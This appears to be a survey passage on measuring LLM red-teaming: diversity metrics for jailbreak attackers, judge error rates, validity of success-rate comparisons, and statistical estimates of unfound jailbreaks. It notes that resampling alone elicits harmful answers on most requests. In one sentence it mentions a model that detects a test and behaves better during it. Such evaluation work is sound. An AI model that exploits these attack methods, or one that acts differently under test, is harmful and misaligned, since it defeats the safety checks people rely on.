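Researchers can measure variety in technique alone by comparing attacks that target the same behaviour. *X-Teaming* (2025) drew ten attack plans at random for each behaviour and compared their personas, contexts and approaches. For one behaviour, the average difference was 0.82, where values near 1 mean very dissimilar plans. The personas included a journalist and a drama teacher, but both may get past the refusal in the same way, by giving a professional reason for asking.

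### Shared wording

Lochab and colleagues tested VERA using Self-BLEU, which is roughly the share of a prompt's word sequences that also appear in other prompts from the same collection.

Self-BLEU measures variety by how much wording texts share, not by whether they mean different things. It would treat "How do I bake bread?" and "How do I bake salmon?" as similar because they share four of their five words and three of their four two-word sequences, though they ask about different foods. "What is the recipe for a loaf?" asks for the same thing as the first question but would count as new because the two have no words in common. A collection of random strings would get an almost perfect score for variety.

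Self-BLEU remains common. To match earlier work, *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a version of it as its main diversity score, one that compares only single words and so ignores their order. Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a collection grows, because each prompt is compared with more prompts that it could match.

### Distance between embeddings

Prompts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together. The diversity score is the average distance between pairs of embeddings. This distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

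This scores the two questions about bread as similar. But it also places a question about bread far from one about repairing a bicycle, even if both are plain requests, and may place a plain question about bread close to a story about baking it. The score can therefore reflect topic more than technique, in line with Wang and colleagues' objection.

The average also hides repetition. Suppose one attacker writes the same bread question 50 times and the same bicycle question 50 times, and the two questions are 0.9 apart. The average distance between its prompts is about 0.45. Another attacker writes 100 different cooking questions, each 0.45 from all the others. Both get about the same score, although the first wrote only two different prompts.

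### Counting clusters

Counting groups of similar prompts avoids this problem. Kwon and colleagues use greedy clustering, which typically takes the prompts one at a time, adds each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new cluster. They set the similarity threshold at 0.7.

Suppose the collection contains four questions, one each about bread, bread rolls, cake and bicycles. Their similarities to the bread question are 0.85 for rolls, 0.60 for cake and 0.10 for bicycles. A threshold of 0.9 gives four clusters. At 0.7, rolls join bread, leaving three. At 0.5, cake joins them too, leaving two. The threshold defines what counts as "different", so no single count is the correct one.

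Kwon and colleagues tested how the threshold affected their results. As they raised it, the counts soon levelled off for most attackers but kept rising for the plain GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet. They take Stable-GFlowNet's steep rise as a sign that its attacks span many distinct domains.

The evidence for that is weak. Raising the threshold splits prompts that are already similar, and at a threshold near 1, every prompt that isn't a copy gets its own cluster. The number of clusters can therefore increase more for an attacker with many successes. The clustering results from one set of runs show how much more.

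| Attacker | Successful prompts | Greedy clustering | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Jailbreak-R1's 79 successful attacks already form 78 clusters, so a higher threshold can add at most one more. Stable-GFlowNet could gain up to 869 clusters, all by splitting groups of similar prompts. The plain GFlowNet's count also rises with the threshold, even though its prompts are extremely repetitive. The counts at low thresholds would be better evidence of distinct domains, because only large differences separate clusters there.

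The clustering method matters as much as the threshold. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups and can leave isolated prompts out, so Jailbreak-R1 falls from 78 clusters to 8, precisely because its prompts are so unlike one another. Louvain, which groups prompts through a network of their similarities, agrees closely with greedy clustering. Stable-GFlowNet comes first with all three methods, which supports the ranking better than any single count does. (Shelar and Desell's 3,139 prompts, which formed anywhere from 10 to 463 species, are a more extreme case.)

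### Counting harm categories

The last common measure is the number of harm categories in which an attack succeeded. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it for k categories as

C = (1/k) Σ 1[highest score in category j > τⱼ]

The term in brackets is 1 if at least one prompt passes the threshold τⱼ for that category and 0 otherwise. The paper includes this measure because a search can reach a high raw count of discoveries by finding many variants of one jailbreak.

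If the categories are baking, soups and grilling, one request from each gives full coverage, while 100 different baking requests cover a third. Coverage doesn't measure variety in technique, and a category with one lucky success counts as much as one with 500. Coverage also depends on how the judge assigns categories. None of the attackers that Kwon and colleagues tested found a successful attack in the sex crimes category, perhaps because the judge classified such attacks as violent crime.

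All four measures were calculated for the same attackers. The figures are averages over three trials, except the category counts and Rainbow Teaming's success rate, which comes from the 38 successes above.

| Attacker | Prompts that succeed | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Embedding distance | Clusters | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 2.5% | 0.13 | 0.72 | 21 | 3 |
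| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 18 | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 0.07 | 0.80 | 75 | 7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3.7% | 0.29 | 0.79 | 33 | 5 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 134 | 7 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks fourth of the five by self-BLEU and by embedding distance but first by number of clusters. Some of this difference comes from sample size. The successful prompts from in-context learning, which gives the attacker examples instead of training it, contained only about 350 different words. This suggests that Kwon and colleagues calculated the wording scores from successful prompts alone, about 26 for in-context learning and 950 for Stable-GFlowNet. With more prompts, there are more chances for both repeated wording and new clusters. Drawing the same number of successes from each attacker would make the comparison fairer.

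Diversity scores for the same attack also differ between studies. *OpenRT* (2026) gives Rainbow Teaming a score below 0.001, because its version produced virtually identical prompts for different requests. Kwon and colleagues reported 0.79, evidently for a different set-up. Low diversity also doesn't mean that an attack is weak. *OpenRT* found that Mousetrap scored only 0.174 for diversity but succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.2.

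### When two success rates are comparable

Diversity scores usually appear beside a success rate, and readers often compare those rates across studies. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are invalid. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and consider a comparison of two rates justified if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own probability.

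To define the probability, a study has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and what the attacker knows and may do. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, however many patients it had.

Their main example is Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a target model uses to sample its answers. Its inventors reported success on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation had 392 answers to choose from for each request, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG had one.

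Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 answers per request under every setting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. Sampling more randomly barely changed this average, but it gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and those small chances add up over 49 tries.

Plain resampling can therefore work about as well as elaborate attacks. When the team sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one successful answer. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best method on that model and under 60% for many others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat resampling with the same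 number of tries.

Even the label "Top-1" can refer to different quantities. In that comparison of 17 methods, it meant that at least one attempt succeeded for a request, while in the GPTFuzzer paper it meant the success rate of the single best template.

The requests may not be harmful, either. The comparison of 17 methods included ten requests under "political activities" and reported success rates above 80% for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe.

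Judge errors can break the second condition even when two studies use the same judge. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected recorded rate is

recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags as successes. Suppose half the attacks on each of models A and B succeed, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each model correctly. If its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% on A, the recorded success rate is 46%. If its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30% on B, the recorded rate is 60%. B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

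The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT scored the same attack at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### False successes on a robust target

The same formula shows why judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. For example, a judge might catch every harmful response in a set of 10,000 but wrongly flag 2% of the rest.

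| Truly harmful responses | Real successes recorded | False successes recorded | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

At 1%, about two thirds of the recorded successes are false, although the judge is right about 98% of all responses.

Few current judges have a false positive rate as low as 2%. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, wrongly marked 5.8% of failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. At the 3.9% rate, if 1% of responses were truly harmful, about four in five recorded successes would be false.

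The JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of the 330 responses in the second set, but over a third of those it flagged as successes were failures. Its accuracy hides this problem because only 73 of the responses were real successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time.

*JailMeter* (2026) had earlier tested judges on the second set and found some that erred in opposite directions. JailbreakRadar caught 98.6% of the successes, but 71% of the attacks it flagged as successful had failed. StrongREJECT caught only 25.7% of the successes. In Mu's test, StrongREJECT came second, and its scores imply that it caught at least 74% of the same successes. The two studies probably ran StrongREJECT's instructions on different language models. A judge's published error rate may therefore not hold when another team uses a judge with the same name.

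Error rates also vary with the subject. The judge that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses about chemical threats and under 3% in every other domain. It missed about a third of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. For two of the four models in this check, the team balanced the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, so the rates could differ on an ordinary mix.

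*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst figures. Human labelers checked 6,642 responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection.

That result applies to difficult cases, because every response in the test had already passed one judge, which removed the easy refusals. The other judges would look much better on a full set of responses, but the difficult cases are the ones that end up in a count of successes. Agreement between judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

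The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions of a request, from first place to last. They also recommend collecting several flagged responses per behaviour, because one is weak evidence when precision is 22%. Five would have about a 70% chance of including a real success if the judge's errors were independent, but a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may well misclassify the next.

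### How false successes create variety

A false success can add more to a diversity score than a real one. Suppose the 100 real successes in the example exploit five weaknesses between them and form five clusters, while the 198 false ones are all sorts of prompts that got harmless replies and form 150 clusters. The study would report 155 kinds of attack, of which 150 don't work. Self-BLEU and embedding distance would also show more variety than the real successes have.

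Category counts are even easier to inflate. If a model gives 200 harmless responses in each of six harm categories, a judge with a 2% false positive rate has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one response in any given category, and about a 90% chance of making all six categories appear covered.

False successes may form a single large cluster rather than scatter if one odd kind of reply repeatedly fools the judge, as gibberish can during training. Such a cluster inflates the success rate but hardly affects the number of clusters. Missed successes lower the measured variety, especially if the judge fails to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harmful answer.

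Scattered judging errors matter most for attackers with few successes. When Kwon and colleagues rescored the attacks with ShieldGemma, Jailbreak-R1 lost more than two thirds of its clusters, falling from 75 to 23, while Stable-GFlowNet lost only a fifth. The lost clusters weren't necessarily false, since ShieldGemma may have missed real successes. Having people read a few responses from each cluster would help show which were real, with far less work than reading every success.

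### Figures to report together

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate, and for showing individual runs and intervals when there are only a few runs. Together with the problems above, that suggests reporting at least the following:

- the success rate per attempt and per behaviour, with the number of tries and the target's sampling settings, beside the rate for plain requests sent the same number of times
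- the judge's false positive and false negative rates, checked by people on responses from each target and each attack method
- the number of clusters at several thresholds, calculated from equal numbers of successes
- the number of topics and the number of techniques as separate counts, with the behaviour held fixed when counting techniques
- the results of each run, with intervals.

For Stable-GFlowNet, Kwon and colleagues report the success rate per attempt, the variation over three trials, cluster counts under different thresholds and methods, and a recount with a second judge. They do not report human-checked error rates for the judge or a count of techniques.

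## What can be said about the failures that no search has found?

The jailbreaks that a search has found give some information about the ones it has missed. If almost every new success repeats an earlier kind, that search probably has little left to find, whereas it probably has much more to find if half of the new successes are of new kinds. Statistical methods can estimate how much is left. Related methods forecast rare failures from a small test, or calculate what a test with no failures implies about the failure rate.

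### Missing mass

Missing mass is the probability that the next sample is of a kind not yet seen. Suppose that each success an attacker produces is of kind i with probability wᵢ, independently of the others. (The kinds depend on how a study sorts its attacks.) After n successes, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − wᵢ)^n, so on average the missing mass is

Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)^n

Nobody knows the probabilities wᵢ, but the number of kinds seen exactly once gives a good estimate of this sum. Kind i turns up exactly once in n successes with probability n wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)^(n−1), because any of the n successes could be the one. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, then on average

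f₁/n = Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)^(n−1)

The right-hand side is the average missing mass after n − 1 successes, which is almost the same as after n. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the exact version, in which the average number of kinds seen once in n + 1 samples, divided by n + 1, equals the average missing mass after n samples. The ratio f₁/n is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher.

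If 30 of 1,000 successes are each the only example of their kind, the next success has about a 3% chance of being of a new kind. The chance per attempt is lower. If the attacker succeeds on 2% of its attempts, the next attempt has about a 0.06% chance of producing a new kind of success.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the error is below about 16 percentage points, so the true figure in the example could be as high as about 19%. With 100,000 samples, the bound falls to 1.6 points. Typical errors are smaller, but an estimate of 3% can still be off by 3 points.

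A missing mass of 3% could belong to a handful of kinds or to thousands. In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) derived an upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen kind. For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.8%, however many kinds there are. If the missing mass is 3%, at least four kinds must therefore share it. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen kinds is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With f₁ = 30 and f₂ = 15, the estimate is 30 unseen kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound. It also extends missing mass to include kinds that a system has seen too few times to handle reliably. None of these figures measures how harmful the unseen kinds are.

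### From fuzzers to users

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these estimators to software fuzzing. It compares fuzzing to a wildlife survey, in which each input is an animal and the path it takes through the program's code is its species.

In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, and 447 paths had each occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

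Böhme treats a crash as a different species from a normal run along the same path. Until AFL finds a crash, any crash would be a new species, so the missing mass is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new code instead of new paths.

Estimates of how many species remain can be less reliable. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and Chao1 implied a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total had settled at 5,408. If the later total is right, AFL had found 91% of the paths after 12 hours, rather than the 78% that Böhme's estimate gave at the time.

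A fuzzer's inputs don't resemble what people do with a program, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) sample from users instead in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They treat each report from a beta tester as a sample and each distinct defect as a kind. If n reports include s defects that appear only once, then s/n is, on average, at least as high as the chance that the next encounter is with an undiscovered defect. It tends to be slightly too high because it counts every defect reported once as a sign of undiscovered ones, though some are fairly common defects that happened to appear once.

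The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. But s/n was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples, so a developer with a single sample would need to add a margin for sampling error to get a dependable bound.

The method requires a count of how many people encountered each defect. Public bug archives usually list a defect once, however many people it affected, which would push s/n towards 1. A collection of jailbreaks has the same problem if its editors have removed duplicates.

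Repairs also make the estimate outdated. If 30% of users hit a known defect and the developer repairs it, all of them will go on to whatever lies behind it, which the old s/n doesn't cover. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore limit their claim to the software in its current state. In that state, they argue, defects hidden behind other defects need no special treatment, since only users who get past the first defect can reach the second. Safety tuning changes a language model in the same way that repairs change software, so a developer who has tuned a model against known jailbreaks needs a new sample.

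### Why a collapsed attacker looks complete

An attacker that has collapsed onto a few prompts soon stops producing new kinds of attack, so its estimated missing mass falls close to zero. The estimate is correct for that attacker, which is unlikely to produce anything new, but the target may still have many weaknesses that the attacker never tests.

Kwon and colleagues' comparison of attackers shows how misleading this can be. They didn't report how many clusters contained a single success, but their totals limit the possible number. For example, if 79 successes form 78 clusters, then 77 of the clusters must have one member and the other must have two.

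| Attacker | Successes | Clusters | Good-Turing estimate of missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | at most 1.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | at most 11% |
| In-context learning | 29 | 23 | at least 59% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 97% |

The missing mass is very low for the plain GFlowNet and very high for Jailbreak-R1, even though Jailbreak-R1 found five times as many clusters with a twelfth of the successes. A low missing mass is reassuring only if the source is broad enough to produce the failures that matter.

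The calculation also assumes that the source stays the same while it produces the samples. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new paths and changes them further, so its chance of finding a particular error goes up as it runs. Böhme found that the estimates nevertheless improved as AFL ran for longer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analyses this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it. An attacker model changes in a similar way during training, so a researcher should stop the training before drawing the samples.

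### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

Good-Turing counts kinds of success, so it can't distinguish one failed attempt from another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed attempts by measuring the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that prompt x succeeds on one try. Two prompts may both be refused in an ordinary test, even though one works once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

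Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds. Among n prompts, the most dangerous has a success probability of about Q(n). A test of 1,000 prompts gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the problem is to extrapolate to, say, Q(100,000).

Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p(x)), which rises with p(x). They then plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, this plot approaches a straight line at high scores for many distributions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. For the probabilities, the line means that

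−log Q(n) = C × n^(−d)

where C and d come from the fit. Suppose that −log Q(n), in natural logarithms, is 16 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000. It halves with every tenfold increase, so it should be 4 at n = 10,000 and 2 at n = 100,000. The corresponding success probabilities are about 1 in 9 million, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 55 and 1 in 7. Trying each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly produce no success, yet the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would include one that works every seventh time.

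To check their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the target would produce a specific sentence containing the harmful information, because they could calculate this without sampling answers. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

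The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and this average cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which for sets of 10,000 prompts fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test prompts to about 19 with 1,000.

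The method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

A smaller experiment came closer to real jailbreaking. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test prompt worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, and a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer.

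Forecasts based on ten values depend heavily on which prompts are in the test, and a small test may not reach the range in which the line is straight. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose whether a red-teamer should spend a fixed budget on a cheap attacker model or an expensive one. The choice was correct in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct in 79% of cases.

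All of these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users whose prompts change over time.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Forecasting requires p(x) for many prompts, and small values of p(x) take many samples to measure. If p(x) is 1 in 10,000, it takes 10,000 answers on average to see one success. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to measure these small values in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April.

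They began with the method that takes more compute, sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open models, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer in the 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Judge errors could account for part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if every answer were a refusal. The judge must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, because it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests, and random errors at a rate of one in 50,000 would be enough to produce that figure. It may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

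The cheaper method is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the target by activation steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it away from refusing. They sample k answers from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's chance of a harmful answer as

(1/k) Σ h(y) × P(y | x)/U(y | x)

Here h(y) is 1 if the judge labels answer y harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and U are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the unsafe version. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contribute to this estimate, whereas 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

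The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, or a few large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. They test different settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the settings that best match the original's harmful answers.

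The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some published estimates are far too small to check by direct sampling, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Very low estimates may also miss harmful answers that the original model occasionally gives but the unsafe version seldom does.

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the chance for another.

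They then used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request ended up in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new requests.

The method needs the target's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models, though their developers can.

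### Rare behaviour over a distribution of prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, RareTrap, varies the prompts and needs only the target's replies. For the open models in the study, the researchers also remove the randomness from the answers, so the resulting probability depends only on the prompts.

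RareTrap makes a prompt by drawing 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converting them into 40 tokens using the internal representations of a small language model, called the surrogate. The prompts are close to random strings of tokens, but anyone with the same surrogate and settings can reproduce their distribution and compare several target models on it.

The behaviours are wasteful rather than harmful. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and the other is extreme repetition. To estimate how often they occur, Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

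1. Draw 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the kept prompts until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes an answer below the threshold.
3. Keep the best 100 of the new set, raise the threshold, and repeat until at least a tenth of the answers reach 20,000 tokens.

One prompt in ten passes each round, so the estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the share of the last set that reaches the target length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last set reached the 20,000-token target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one answer that long, too few for a reliable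 estimate.

GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. With the same surrogate, the figures for ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four cases where the researchers used both methods. The researchers have not tested the accuracy of the smallest estimates.

Changing the surrogate could change a result by a factor of about 60. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the models fail in actual use.

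In principle, the same procedure could estimate how often an attacker model's prompts succeed, using the judge's score in place of answer length. But the method needs intermediate steps, such as an answer of 2,000 tokens on the way to one of 20,000. If the target model refuses everything, the judge may give nearly the same score to every prompt. VERA's training stalls on such targets for the same reason.

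### What a clean test can prove

Many safety tests end with no harmful responses. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and it is tested on the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is 0.999^520, or 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, or 77%, at the lower rate. The ratio of these chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44% after a test with no harmful responses.

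The same test provides much stronger evidence when the harm rate in question is higher. Kaur defines false certification as a clean result from a model that does have the stated harm rate.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to hold false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

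For a common type of failure, then, a few hundred prompts are enough. Kaur finds that with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response if the suspected failure rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if the suspected rate is lower.

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the harm rate. Painsky derives this limit by setting (1 − θ)^n, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts when the harm rate is θ, equal to 0.05. For small θ, the limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. With a fixed source and independent samples, this limit is tighter than the Good-Turing bound whenever more than three kinds of failure have appeared exactly once. Good-Turing is more useful for estimating whether other kinds remain after a search has found some failures.

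All of these numbers assume that the prompts are independent and that the judge is right. Many test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template, which tend to fail or succeed together. If each group has 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the judge misses jailbreaks. The judge on FAR.AI's leaderboard missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, and with that error rate, the 299 prompts in the table would have to increase to 391.

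### What adaptive search changes

An adaptive attacker uses each reply to choose the next prompt, so its prompts aren't independent. An expert who sends a hundred prompts in this way has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur therefore counts whole campaigns. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

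((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 1/9. A fixed test comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio. Adaptive search can therefore gather evidence of safety far more efficiently, as long as it usually fails against safe models. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the ratio is only 2/3, and if q₀ equals q₁, a failed campaign provides no evidence, even if the attack success rate is high.

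Kaur's values for q₁ and q₀ are illustrative, and the real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate q₁, a tester needs a model known to be vulnerable in the relevant way. Developers often have such models but almost never report how well their attacks do against them. To estimate q₀, a tester needs a model known to be acceptably safe. If "acceptably safe" means having no universal jailbreak, the AI Security Institute had not found such a model by the end of 2025. If the target detects a test and behaves better during it, the failed campaign would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

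### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Ordinary users' prompts are the right source to sample for estimating accidental harm. If one prompt in a million leads to a harmful response, a service that handles a billion prompts will produce about a thousand harmful responses a day. A developer can estimate this rate from logs or a beta test and decide whether it is acceptable.

An attacker chooses prompts because they might work. A technique that appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion may appear in every prompt that an attacker sends. Kaur points out that finding no failures in a test on one distribution sets no limit on the harm rate under another, unless we know something about how the two are related. All the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that contains almost all of the attacker's prompts.

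Test sets match ordinary use poorly. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the users' prompts. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that a search which optimises its prompts can find failures so rare that no user would meet them. Such a search can also miss failures that users would meet, by looking among the wrong kinds of prompt.

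Even a valid upper limit on the success rate offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If none of 520 test prompts succeeds, the success rate could still be 0.57% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

FAR.AI's search shows the same problem on a larger scale. None of its 1,000 random combinations of building blocks was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, fewer than 0.3% of all such combinations should work. But there are more than 10^8 valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The 0.3% limit also doesn't apply to jailbreaks that use a technique outside the catalogue, so there could be any number of those.

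A determined attacker doesn't choose among these combinations at random either. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a Good-Turing estimate applies to an attacker only if the attacker has no more resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An attacker with more time or a better method could find failures at a higher rate than the estimate.

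## Do models trained on more varied attacks resist new ones?

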